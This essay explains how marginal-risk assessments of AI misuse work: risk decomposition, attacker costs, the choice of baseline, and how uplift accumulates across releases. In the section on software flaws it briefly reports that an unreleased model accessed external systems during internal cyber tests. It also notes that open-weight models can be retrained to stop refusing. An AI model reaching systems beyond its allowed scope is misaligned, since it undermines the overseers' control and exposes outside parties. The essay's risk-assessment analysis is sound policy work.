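# Which kinds of cost marginal-risk assessments of AI misuse should count

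## What a marginal-risk assessment measures

A marginal-risk assessment estimates how much an AI model adds to the risk that someone deliberately causes harm, compared with what that person could do without the model. AI developers use these estimates to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to put on it. Governments have used the same idea to decide whether to restrict whole classes of models.

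Bicycle theft can illustrate the terms. Suppose twenty thieves in a town each make fifty attempts a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a bicycle costs $300 to replace. The town loses 100 bicycles a year, or $30,000. Then a hardware shop opens and sells cheap bolt cutters. Now 15% of attempts succeed, and losses rise to $45,000 a year. This total is the absolute risk, which includes all the expected harm of this kind, whatever its cause. The baseline is the town without the shop. The shop's marginal risk is the difference, $15,000 a year. Uplift is the change for the thieves, whose success rate rose from 10% to 15%.

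Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, use the same definitions for AI and stress that the baseline is a choice. It can be a world without AI, the models of some earlier year, the developer's previous model or a competitor's. Uplift can be measured by dividing the two success rates (a risk ratio of 1.5 for the thieves) or subtracting them (a risk difference of five percentage points). Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer to divide performance with the model by performance with ordinary tools. If a person had no chance of success without the model, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a separate warning sign.

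Marginal-risk assessments measure a difference in risk, even though the total is what harms people, mostly because the total is so hard to estimate. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little data from which to estimate their probability, but a comparison can still be meaningful when both absolute numbers are unreliable. *MARIA* (2025), a framework for replacing existing processes with AI rather than for misuse, rests on a similar argument that the old and new systems can be compared even if nobody ever learns the right answers against which to score them. Measuring the difference also avoids attributing all computer break-ins to the newest model, since criminals were breaking into computers long before chatbots existed.

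*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, as opposed to creating a new one. It also recommends measuring the increase in absolute units. A five per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would be a disaster, while the same rise in deaths from sharks would hardly show up in the statistics.

Older industries often limit total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. A limit on marginal risk does not cap the total, and the paper warns that if the baseline keeps moving, total risk can climb without anyone noticing. A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* objects on moral grounds that a laboratory with a 1%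 monthly chance of starting a pandemic is not excused by the existence of a second, equally careless one. One reply gives a hypothetical in which developers race to build an AI that could kill everyone. The chance of doom is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. This is a good argument against treating a small marginal risk as permission, but a weaker one against measuring it, since anyone deciding about a particular model still has to know what that model changes.

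### Risk as a product of four numbers

To get from a thief's success rate to a town's losses, the bicycle example multiplied four numbers, and the same product works for AI misuse:

$$R = N \times a \times p \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of people who try, $a$ the attempts each of them makes in a year, $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ the harm per success. Marginal risk is the product with the model available (subscript 1) minus the product in the baseline (subscript 0):

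$$\Delta R = N_1 a_1 p_1 h_1 - N_0 a_0 p_0 h_0$$

The breakdown comes from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI. They count people and attempts separately because a model may lead more people to attempt attacks and may also let existing attackers work faster. To estimate the chance of success, they split an attack into the steps it requires and estimate each one.

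Because the numbers multiply, an assessor who measures only one of them can get the marginal risk badly wrong. Suppose the bolt cutters also attract five more thieves and, by saving time, raise each thief's attempts from 50 to 60. Then 25 thieves make 1,500 attempts, of which 225 succeed, and the town loses $67,500. The marginal risk is $37,500, but an assessor who measured only the success rate would report $15,000, or 40% of that.

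A single product of the four numbers is too coarse for a whole field like cybercrime, because a teenager and an intelligence service differ on all four. Murray and colleagues calculate a separate product for each selected combination of attacker, target and method. They first estimate the baseline from historical frequencies and past cases, then have an expert check it. To test this check, they gave one reviewer a list of twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately false, and the reviewer objected to all three.

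In the companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated that the AI of the time raised total risk in seven of the nine, and none of the four factors consistently accounted for most of the rise. These estimates are uncertain. Human experts estimated the uplift for only one scenario, language models role-playing as experts supplied estimates at scale, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than about probabilities, which is a problem because a model that makes attacks cheaper may affect risk mainly through the quantities.

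### How the idea reached AI policy

Comparing a new technology with what already exists is older than AI. Under the European transport principle GAMAB, a French acronym for "globally at least as good", a new system must be no more dangerous than the current state of the art.

The idea took hold in AI during a debate about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A developer cannot take such a model back or see what people do with it. In October 2023 a US executive order required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of these models. While that work was under way, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the debate was missing the comparison that mattered, which was how far open models raised the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search.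 Researchers had shown, for instance, that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the internet could too.

Five months later, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published its report and defined the relevant risks in much the same way, as marginal risks relative to other existing technologies, including closed models. Under this definition, a harm that a closed model makes equally easy does not count against an open one. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for emerging risks but not restrict the models then available.

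Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each published a safety framework in February 2025 that refers to what a model adds beyond other tools, and OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a section titled "marginal risk". By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues counted at least six that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. However, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline already includes other AI models.

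### The six steps of Kapoor and colleagues

Kapoor and colleagues also set out six steps that a complete assessment has to include. They adapted the steps from threat modelling in computer security, and tried them on software that finds security holes automatically and on sexual images of real people altered without their consent.

1. Threat identification. The assessor names the misuse, the method, and the people who might attempt it, with their resources. "Cybersecurity" is too broad for this purpose, since finding a security hole and writing malware need separate analyses.

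2. Existing risk. How much of this harm happens without open models? Attackers have long had fuzzing tools, which bombard a program with malformed input until something breaks. For altered images there were Photoshop and face-swapping software, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000.

3. Existing defences. These include laws, bounties for people who report security holes, and email filters that stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

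4. Evidence of marginal risk. Here the assessor asks what the model adds, given the risk and the defences that already exist. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for security holes with open models. When they showed a published piece of flawed code to ChatGPT, which is closed, and to Llama 2, which is open, both found the flaw. With images the evidence was plain. People were adapting open models to depict specific individuals, non-experts could use the results, and there were real victims.

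5. Ease of defending against the new risk. Defenders can use models too, and Google had already used them to extend a fuzzing tool's coverage. Image generators are a harder case, because many of them run on a phone and nobody can recall the copies. That leaves action against the specially adapted models and against the distribution of the images.

6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analysis of security holes assumes, among other things, that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will spend money on using them.

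"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that the marginal risk of open models was low for finding security holes and considerable for altered images. Both conclusions are about the models of February 2024, and the first depends on assumptions that might not hold for better models.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven published studies of misuse against the six steps, one study for each of seven kinds of harm, and found all but the study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material incomplete. Four of the seven scored nothing on evidence of marginal risk: those on spear phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient), malware, disinformation and biological weapons. The disinformation study did measure a cost, and showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. Kapoor and colleagues did not accept this as evidence of marginal risk, because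 the study had not examined whether there was demand for more propaganda, whether the propaganda worked, or what it cost to distribute. They thought that running fake accounts and keeping them clear of moderators probably costs far more than the writing.

This was a small sample, and some of the studies were not designed to compare open models with anything. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. The review establishes that evidence was lacking in early 2024, but this does not show that the risk was low. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still reports that most evaluations fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and other models.

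### Three kinds of evidence and one disagreement

Assessors draw on three main kinds of evidence. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly give some participants the model and others only the baseline tools, then compare how well they do. Tests of the model alone, usually benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), measure what it can do without human help. Records of real misuse, such as incident reports, show what attackers have done with AI.

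Trials are slow and expensive, and the model they tested may be out of date by the time the results appear. They have also been poorly reported. Of the nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four gave no sample size and only one released its data. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat on the next model, but someone still has to guess how a score translates into attacks. Incident reports come closest to measuring actual harm, but in late 2025 Murray and colleagues judged that there were too few involving AI for statistical analysis.

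Better evidence of all three kinds would still leave one dispute unresolved. Suppose a shop in the next town, an hour away by bus, had always sold bolt cutters at twice the new shop's price. Two assessors agree on these facts. One concludes that the new shop adds nothing, because any thief who wanted bolt cutters could already get them. The other notes that a thief now saves two hours of travel and half the money, and expects more people to get bolt cutters for theft as a result.

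The argument about pathogens works the same way. If the information was already on the internet, an assessor who asks whether the attack was possible before will find little marginal risk in a model that repeats it. An assessor who asks what the attack used to require will want to know how many weeks a novice needed to find that information, understand it and discard what was wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats the two questions as one when it assigns minimal added risk to capabilities "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". Many capabilities are accessible but not cheap, and their assessed marginal risk depends on what the assessor counts, which may be the attacker's money, time, skill or access, or the scale and quality of attack that these make possible.

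## Choosing which of the attacker's costs to measure

The inputs to an attack are money, time, skill, and access to the right tools, information or materials. The outputs are scale, or how many targets the attack reaches, and quality, or how often it works and how much harm it then does. An AI model can change all six, and they affect different factors of the risk: the number of people who try ($N$), their attempts per year ($a$), the chance of success ($p$) and the harm per success ($h$).

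### What goes into an attack

The obvious unit for money is dollars per attack or per target. Assessors add up what the attacker would have to buy, such as a list of stolen passwords, a programmer's hours or a subscription to the model. A fall in price mostly raises $a$, because the same budget pays for more attempts, but it also raises $N$ if the old price kept some people out. The dollar cost depends on the attacker, however. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a handbook section on costing attacks, prices every task as if the attacker hired somebody to do it, and suggests that hours may be a more useful unit for an attacker with the skill to work alone. If a model saves such an attacker forty hours of unpaid work, an assessor who counts only dollars records no saving.

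Time can mean hours of work or days on the calendar. Researchers can time the participants in an uplift trial, or ask specialists how long each task takes. The evaluation manual of the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, rates attacks partly by elapsed time, on a scale from less than a day to more than six months. Saved hours raise $a$, though they don't lead to more attacks if the attacker only ever wanted one. Finishing in fewer days can also raise $p$, if the attacker has to finish before somebody notices. Saving one kind of time often saves little of the other. For example, if a job takes ten hours of work and a three-week wait for a delivery, a model that does the work in one hour cuts the labour by 90% but hardly changes the finishing date.

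Skill has no natural unit, so assessors rank it in levels. The levels in the Common Criteria manual are layman, proficient and expert, plus one for attacks that need experts from several unrelated fields. Assessors can run a trial to find the lowest level at which people succeed, with and without the model. If the model lowers that level, $N$ rises because more people could attempt the attack, and $p$ rises for those who would have tried anyway.

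Comparing the model directly with experts costs less than a trial, but the result depends heavily on which skill the assessor tests. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, tested AI models on computer-based protein design, which has both medical and harmful uses, and gave some of the same tasks to eleven human specialists. The specialists averaged 0.55 out of 1 on planning the work, while the best model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, scored 0.92. But the specialists averaged 0.86 on running a design tool, and GPT-OSS 120B scored zero. An assessor who had tested only planning would have concluded that GPT-OSS 120B was better than an expert. Even a well-chosen skill test doesn't measure how many of the people who gain the ability from a model want to do harm.

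Access is often a yes-or-no matter, though an assessor can also count the people who have it or the checks they must pass. The direct test is to search for the document, ask a supplier whether it would sell to a stranger, or see whether the model refuses. An attacker needs access to the model too, and seven of the fifteen models that Cai and colleagues tested refused every task. If an essential item is out of reach, $p$ is zero whatever the attacker's other resources, and opening up access raises $N$. But measuring access alone makes the internet look far more useful to an attacker than it is, because anyone can download a technical paper that only a few hundred people can put to use. It also misses the help a model gives by explaining the paper to everyone else, since access to the paper stays the same.

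### What comes out

Assessors measure scale by giving attackers the same budget with and without the model and counting the attempts, targets or people they reach. Murray and colleagues call the gain "volume uplift". It mostly raises $a$, but where a single attempt reaches many people, as with a propaganda broadcast, it counts towards $h$. The usual mistake is to assume that everything else stays the same. Ten times as many fraudulent emails will not produce ten times as many victims if they go to the same inboxes, or if the higher volume helps a filter recognise them.

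Quality covers the chance of success, $p$, as a percentage, and the harm, $h$, in dollars or deaths. Murray and colleagues similarly split gains in quality into "efficacy uplift", a higher chance of success, and "target uplift", the ability to go after larger, more valuable and better defended victims. A trial can measure the chance of success, at least on a harmless stand-in for the attack, but assessors mostly have to estimate harm from past cases.

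An average success rate can fall while the damage rises. Suppose elite teams make 100 attempts a year and 20 succeed. A new model leads amateurs to make 900 more attempts, and nine of those succeed. The success rate drops from 20% to 2.9%, but the number of successful attacks rises from 20 to 29. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) includes this effect in its estimates for an AI with the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It sorts cyberattacks into five tiers, from commodity malware to the strategic compromise of a country. In the top two tiers, the attempts that AI adds come largely from less skilled people and succeed less often than existing attacks. In the lower three, AI adds attempts and those attempts also succeed more often.

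### Fixing the attack or fixing the budget

An attacker can use the same advantage to make an attack cheaper or bigger. An assessor can therefore either hold the attack fixed and measure how far its cost falls, or hold the budget fixed and measure how much more the attacker gets for it. The results can look very different.

A gang that impersonates a bank might spend $9,000 setting up the fake website and the accounts that receive the money, plus $10 researching and writing to each target. Reaching 100 people would then cost $10,000. If a language model cut the cost per target to $1, reaching 100 people would cost $9,100, a saving of 9%. But if the gang still spent $10,000, it would reach 1,000 people, ten times as many as before.

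In general, with a set-up cost $F$ and a cost per target $c$, an attack on $n$ targets costs

$$C(n) = F + cn$$

and a budget $B$ reaches

$$n = \frac{B - F}{c}$$

targets. The set-up makes up most of the bill, so a cut in $c$ hardly changes the total. Once the gang has paid for the set-up, however, $c$ alone determines how many more people it can write to.

Both figures are correct, but neither gives the marginal risk, which depends on what the gang does with the $900. If it keeps the money, nobody is worse off than before. If it writes to 1,000 people and 2% fall for it, there are 20 victims instead of two. It could also stay with 100 targets and spend the money on researching them better. If that raised the response rate to 5%, there would be five victims, and the whole increase would come from the quality of the messages.

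Fixing the attack suits cases where the attacker wants one particular result, such as an assassin or a spy after a single document. Fixing the budget is more realistic for fraud, where the attacker will take as many victims as the money allows. Both figures are correct, so a developer that wants its model to look harmless could report the 9%, while a critic could report the factor of ten. The safest practice is to publish the set-up cost and the cost per target separately, so that readers can work out both figures.

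### Substitutes and binding constraints

Now suppose the bank freezes the gang's accounts after two payments. Even if the gang could write to a million people for free, it would collect from only two. The accounts are the binding constraint, the requirement that stops the attacker, so easing any other requirement doesn't help the gang collect more. The factor of ten was measured correctly, but it no longer affects how much the gang can steal.

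A requirement limits an attacker only if the attacker has no substitute for it. An attacker who lacks a skill can hire a specialist, or save the money and spend time learning the job. The Common Criteria manual says the factors it rates "may be substituted for each other in varying degrees", and tells evaluators to consider the less expensive combination when they estimate what it takes to exploit a weakness.

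The uplift a model gives an attacker is limited by what the attacker could use instead. If a novice can hire an expert for $5,000, a model that replaces the expert is worth at most about $5,000 to that novice. Measured in skill, the same model replaces ten years of training. The two measures agree only if the novice can't hire anyone, which may well be true for the worst crimes, since few experts would help and one of those asked might go to the police.

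The security writer Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, set out a way to calculate with both ideas. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below, broken down into steps. Where the attacker needs all of several steps, their costs add up. Where one of several alternatives will do, only the cheapest counts:

$$C_{\text{all}} = \sum_i C_i, \qquad C_{\text{any}} = \min_i C_i$$

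In his example, a burglar without special equipment can open a safe most cheaply by bribing someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner pays that person better and the bribe rises to $80,000, the burglar's cost rises only to $60,000, the cost of threatening the person instead. Similarly, a tool that halved the price of a $100,000 method would not lower this burglar's cost, since bribery would still cost $20,000. An assessor who looked only at the method the tool affects would report a 50% fall in cost.

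When every step of a task is necessary, the chance of completing it is the product of the chances of completing each step, so one weak step can make success unlikely however strong the others are. Cai and colleagues' benchmark contains eight such steps. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro look about equally capable when their success rates are averaged over the eight, at 69% and 71%. But multiplying the rates gives Gemini 3 Pro a 2.7% chance of completing the whole sequence and Claude Sonnet 4 a 0% chance, because Claude failed one step in every attempt. With only ten attempts per step, Claude's true success rate on that step could still be above zero. The benchmark also gives the model the correct results of earlier steps, which makes it look more capable than it would if it had to rely on its own results. However, a human partner might be good at exactly the step where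 the model fails.

This makes uplift hard to extrapolate. In Murray and colleagues' cyberattack estimates, language models stood in for experts, and their responses often mentioned narrow bottlenecks. According to the responses about an attack on large infrastructure by a well-resourced group, the AI of 2025 could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of a security hole), but an AI that mastered the hardest benchmark tasks probably could. The estimates of success were therefore higher with the more capable AI. If that is right, a model could improve for years at everything except exploits, and an assessor would report almost no uplift until the model could help with those too, when uplift would jump. This pattern is plausible, but the only evidence for it here is the language models' responses.

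### Three attackers

Which requirement binds depends on who is attacking, so an assessor has to name the attacker before choosing the cost.

A lone novice mostly lacks skill and access, so cutting the price of an attack from $500 to $50 does little for someone who could not have made it work at either price. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, write that lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while their lack of expertise and the physical work still hold them back. For biological attacks, the missing expertise includes practical laboratory know-how that written instructions leave out. The most useful measurement for novices is therefore how much the model changes their ability to complete the whole attack, or as much of it as researchers can safely test. Measuring only the information they gain would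 count help with something that may not have been what stopped them. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) suggested that, for biological weapons, the stronger barriers might come after the information stage.

A criminal group can hire people, so skill matters to it mainly as a wage expense. But it can't lose money for long, so the right measure for such a group is the cost per successful victim, including the cost of getting the money out. Suppose each victim of the fake bank loses $3,000, and the accounts can handle any number of payments. Without the model, the gang would spend $10,000 to steal $6,000, so it doesn't pursue the fraud. With the model, the same $10,000 brings in $60,000. The gang could already commit the fraud, but the model makes it profitable by cutting the cost per victim from $5,000 to $500. How many more gangs would then commit this fraud is a separate estimate. Chan and colleagues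 add that organised groups can pool skills and infrastructure, so a model that supplies the one thing a group lacks may help it more than it would help someone who lacks everything.

A state already employs experts and can pay for more, so its uplift in skill may be close to nothing. It may still care a great deal about time and scale, because the number of experts it has limits how many operations it can run at once. It may also care about quality, because its targets are the best defended. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less in relative terms but think that even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms, because a state can combine them with specialists, data and laboratories. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1% and a state team's from 50% to 55%. The risk ratio is 10 for the novice and 1.1 for the state, but the risk difference is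 0.9 percentage points for the novice and five for the state. These figures don't include how much harm each would do.

Estimates of how much AI adds to the risk from state attackers are shaky. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* puts the added harm from top-tier attacks at roughly zero, largely because it assumes that an AI of that level does not materially help with operations that need rare access and long-term stealth. Murray and colleagues found the largest proportional uplift in phishing by amateurs, but their estimate of the risk of espionage by the most capable states fell, on the reasoning that AI tools would mislead the operators or slow them down. Small drops in several factors had a large effect when multiplied together. They think the fall is partly an artefact of how the language models handled uncertainty, and they found no clear link between an attacker's ability and the uplift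 across the other scenarios. A lasting fall in risk is also hard to believe because a state can stop using a tool that slows its operators down.

None of the six measures includes the risk of getting caught, which is probably the largest cost for many people. Schneier lists this risk among the ways attackers differ. Organised criminals will risk prison, terrorists may be willing to die, and bored graduate students usually won't do anything illegal. The choice of model can also change the risk, because a developer can watch for misuse of a model it runs itself but not of an open-weight model on someone else's computer. An assessor who leaves this out may miss a reason why a cautious attacker would choose a weaker open model over a stronger closed one.

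### Altered images and software flaws

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk for altered sexual images but low marginal risk for the automated search for security holes, and these verdicts show how much depends on the choice of cost. A skilled person with Photoshop could already make altered sexual images, so open image generators added little to what was possible. But once somebody has adapted a model to the purpose and shared it, non-experts can use it far more easily than Photoshop.

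In this case a few people supply the skill and everyone else benefits. The Common Criteria manual makes a similar distinction. It assumes that whoever finds a way to attack a product also writes a script for repeating the attack on other copies, so discovering an attack and using it can take very different amounts of effort. For altered images, the effort of use had fallen to almost nothing. That raised $N$, because nearly anyone with a laptop who held a grudge could now take part, and it raised $a$, because each further picture took so little work. An assessor who tracked only quality would have missed most of this, since a picture does much the same harm to the person in it whether it took an evening in Photoshop or a minute on a phone.

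Serious attackers already had automated tools for finding security holes, some of them free. Finding a hole is only part of a break-in, and most people who could do the rest already had ways to find holes. Amateurs would still be stuck at the next step if the search became easier. Kapoor and colleagues' verdict of low marginal risk therefore fits the idea of a binding constraint, although they did not put it in those terms.

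However, the two verdicts also rest on different amounts of evidence. Images already had documented victims, while Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attackers who had used open models to automate the search for security holes, perhaps because the models of early 2024 weren't good enough to help much. The low-risk verdict also assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved.

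That assumption is now in doubt. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, one way for a model to reach that level is to find unreported vulnerabilities in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help. Such a model would remove the need for skill and labour in the later steps as well as in the search, so the argument that amateurs would get stuck there would no longer hold. Later that month, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests, and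 that the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

The 2024 verdict was about the open models of its time, and Astra is a later, closed model, so none of this proves the verdict wrong. But still citing "low" as a general finding about AI and security holes relies on an assumption that OpenAI's own tests have called into question.

### Newly possible or cheaper

People often disagree about marginal risk because they disagree about whether to count attacks that have become cheaper or only attacks that were impossible before.

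Counting only new attacks has the advantage of giving a yes-or-no answer that is hard to inflate. Almost every useful technology saves criminals something. Word processors help people write ransom notes, for example, but nobody assesses their marginal risk. If every saving counted, an assessor could find uplift in any model by timing a small enough task, and the few dangerous capabilities would be hard to pick out of a long list of conveniences. The argument is strongest for catastrophes, because a developer worried about mass deaths has good reason to ask first whether its model enables a kind of attack that nobody could carry out before.

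Whether an attack is "possible" depends on who the attacker is and how much they can spend. In the fake bank example, a person with $2,000 cannot attack anybody if the set-up costs $9,000. If a model cuts the set-up cost to $900 and leaves the cost per target at $10, the same person can reach 110 people. The same model therefore makes the same fraud newly possible for this person but only cheaper for the gang with $10,000. An assessor who has a state in mind will find that nearly everything was possible already, so this test can easily understate a model's effect, even though it is hard to inflate.

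It can be hard to tell in practice whether a model gives an attacker a novel capability. Vaccaro and colleagues treat a baseline of zero for a particular user as a warning sign, which specifies who the capability would be new to. But a trial can only show that nobody succeeded in a limited number of tries. If none of 20 participants manages a task without the model, their true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. A small trial is therefore more likely than a large one to record a baseline of zero and make a capability look novel.

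The case for counting cheaper attacks is that most harm comes from common ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* attributes $7.2 billion of AI-enabled harm to its lowest tier, commodity malware and break-ins that take little skill, and practically none to the strategic compromise of a country. Those figures depend on the assumptions behind them, but few people would dispute that the harm from fraud or altered images comes from many attacks of a familiar kind. Security evaluators have long taken reductions in attackers' effort into account. When a product combines several certified parts, the Common Criteria manual lets evaluators skip weaknesses that were already public when the part was certified, unless the effort needed to exploit them has fallen significantly, for instance because of a new technology. Under that rule, the fact that something was already on the internet is a good reason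 to set it aside, but only until it becomes significantly easier to exploit.

The objection to counting savings is that they are easy to find and often irrelevant. A model may cut the cost of writing propaganda by 90% when writing was a small part of the budget, or speed up a step that was never an obstacle. This is a serious problem for assessments that measure only one task, but much less of one if the assessor names an attacker, counts the cost of the whole attack, including the steps the model does not touch, and allows for substitutes. A saving on an irrelevant step then shrinks to almost nothing, as the 50% cut did for the burglar. This method takes more work than a yes-or-no test and is less certain, because the assessor has to estimate every step.

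On this view, an attack becomes newly possible for a given attacker when its cost in money, time, skill or access falls within their means. The rare exceptions are attacks that nobody could previously have carried out with any amount of resources. Otherwise, both camps are looking at the same fall in cost, but the yes-or-no test ignores how large it was and how many attackers it affects. The test is a reasonable simplification for a rule that has to trigger a decision, but a poor way to estimate risk.

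In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tries to cover both. To put a capability on its main watch list, the company requires, among other things, that the resulting harm be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it with existing tools, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An attack that only a state could carry out before would count as new if a novice could now do it. The framework's two levels of danger also correspond roughly to the two sides of the dispute. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm and requires safeguards before release. A "Critical" one could open a route with no ready precedent and requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

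The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only harms that pass all of its tests, which leaves out, for example, a danger that is severe but hard to measure. With the "net new" test, the more pressing worry seems to be that it lets in too much, because the definition sets no minimum saving. Read literally, the gang's 9% saving would satisfy it, since nobody could previously have reached those 100 people for $9,100. The framework also requires severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That requirement excludes the fake bank, but it does not settle how much cheaper a severe attack has to become. OpenAI may settle this in the next version of the framework, which eWeek reported in August 2026 was in preparation. The company would also have to decide whether to keep comparing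 its models with the tools of 2021, the framework's example of what an attacker could use without frontier AI.

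## Choosing what to compare the model with

An assessment can compare a new model with the tools of 2021, which shows how much AI as a whole has increased some danger, or with a model a competitor released last month, which shows how much one more release would add. Both differences count as marginal risk, and they can differ greatly for the same model.

Suppose 18% of novices complete some harmful task with a new model's help. The table gives invented success rates for the same novices with other kinds of help, and the uplift an assessor would report in each case.

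| Baseline | Success rate | Uplift from the new model | Question it answers | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No digital help | 1% | +17 points | What do computers, the internet and AI add together? | Judging how hard the task is; rarely a decision about AI |
| Web search | 4% | +14 points | What does AI add to what is already online? | Whether AI of this kind needs safeguards at all |
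| Tools of a fixed year | 6% | +12 points | How far has the danger grown since that year? | Setting thresholds that keep their meaning over time |
| The developer's previous model | 14% | +4 points | What does this upgrade change? | Whether the old tests and safeguards still suffice |
| Best open-weight model | 15% | +3 points | What does the release add to models nobody can withdraw? | Whether to publish the weights |
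| A competitor's model | 17% | +1 point | What does it add for someone who could use the competitor's? | Whether stricter safeguards than the competitor's prevent much harm |
| A human expert's help | 40% | −22 points | Can the model stand in for a specialist? | Which attackers no longer need to recruit one |

An assessor could truthfully report that the model makes a novice 18 times as likely to succeed, or that it adds one percentage point.

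The choice of baseline can matter just as much with real test results. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released with the open-weight model Beam, includes a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. Beam answered 61% of the questions correctly, which is 30 points above the reference score for human experts but only 0.3 points above the next-best open-weight model, GLM-5.2. All 13 models in the comparison beat the experts' score. An assessor who used the expert baseline would therefore worry about all of them, while one who compared Beam with its open-weight rivals would see almost nothing new.

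The success rates for other AI models have to reflect what an attacker would get in practice. A competitor's model that could explain the whole task but refuses to is a weak baseline. An open-weight model is a stronger baseline than its refusal rate suggests, because people can retrain it to stop refusing. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* makes this point about the company's own Inkling models, and the company tested versions it had retrained.

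Comparing a model with its predecessor is useful for deciding what to test again. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* cites the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends retesting the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, architecture, tools or form of release. But the comparison leaves out the risk the predecessor already posed, so a developer whose last model was dangerous has an easy baseline to meet with the next one.

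The expert baseline matters most for well-funded attackers. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI that would let a well-funded team develop a new chemical or biological weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Using this baseline requires measuring what experts can do, and Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers need to measure human performance more rigorously and report it more openly before comparisons with AI mean much.

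A fixed year stops the baseline from moving, but the choice of year affects what counts as uplift. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, a model reaches the middle of three tiers for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons instead uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023, which would include GPT-4. Any help that GPT-4 gave is therefore uplift under OpenAI's definition but part of the baseline under Anthropic's. OpenAI's tiers for cyberattacks don't specify a year. The lowest covers help equivalent to "publicly available resources", which by 2026 could include many AI models.

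### How small increases accumulate

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) divide baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They worry that developers will drift towards post-AI baselines, under which each model looks safe compared with the last while the models together become unacceptably dangerous.

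The arithmetic is that of compound interest. If every release adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, then after $n$ releases the risk is

$$R_n = R_0 \times 1.1^n$$

and ten releases multiply it by about 2.6. Say a crime costs the public $100 million a year before the first release. The first release adds $10 million a year and the tenth adds $23.6 million, by which time the total is $259 million. All ten developers can truthfully report a 10% increase. If five developers each release two models a year, this takes one year.

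Reporting dollars instead of percentages would show that the increases are growing, but not that the total has more than doubled. A fixed baseline would show the doubling, but the tenth developer would then have to report an increase of 159%, most of which came from the other nine. That figure describes the overall increase well, but it is a poor guide to what happens if the tenth developer cancels its release.

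The baseline does move in practice, although real releases won't each add a steady 10%. Some add nothing, and defenders improve in the meantime. Thinking Machines reports that outside testers of its Inkling models either did not find capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models, or did not find the safeguards meaningfully weaker. When Reflection assessed Beam, it included Inkling among the open-weight models for comparison, and the next developer can include Beam. This doesn't show that either release was dangerous, but developers using this method would not notice a slow rise in risk.

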